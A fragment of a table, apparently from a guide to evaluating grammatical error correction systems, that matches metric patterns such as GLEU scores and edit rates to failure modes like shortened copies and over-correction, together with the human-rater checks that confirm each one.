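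| There are few exact copies, but outputs are much shorter than the references and contain hardly any new words | Shortened copies | Raters find missing content or broken endings |
| GLEU is above the copy score and under-correction is low, but wrong correction is high | Meaningless changes at error sites | Raters prefer the source or report a changed meaning; if they prefer the output, the edits are valid and the references lack them |
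| The model changes many correct rows, and its edit rate is well above the references' | Over-correction | Raters see no improvement; if they prefer the output, the references are too conservative |
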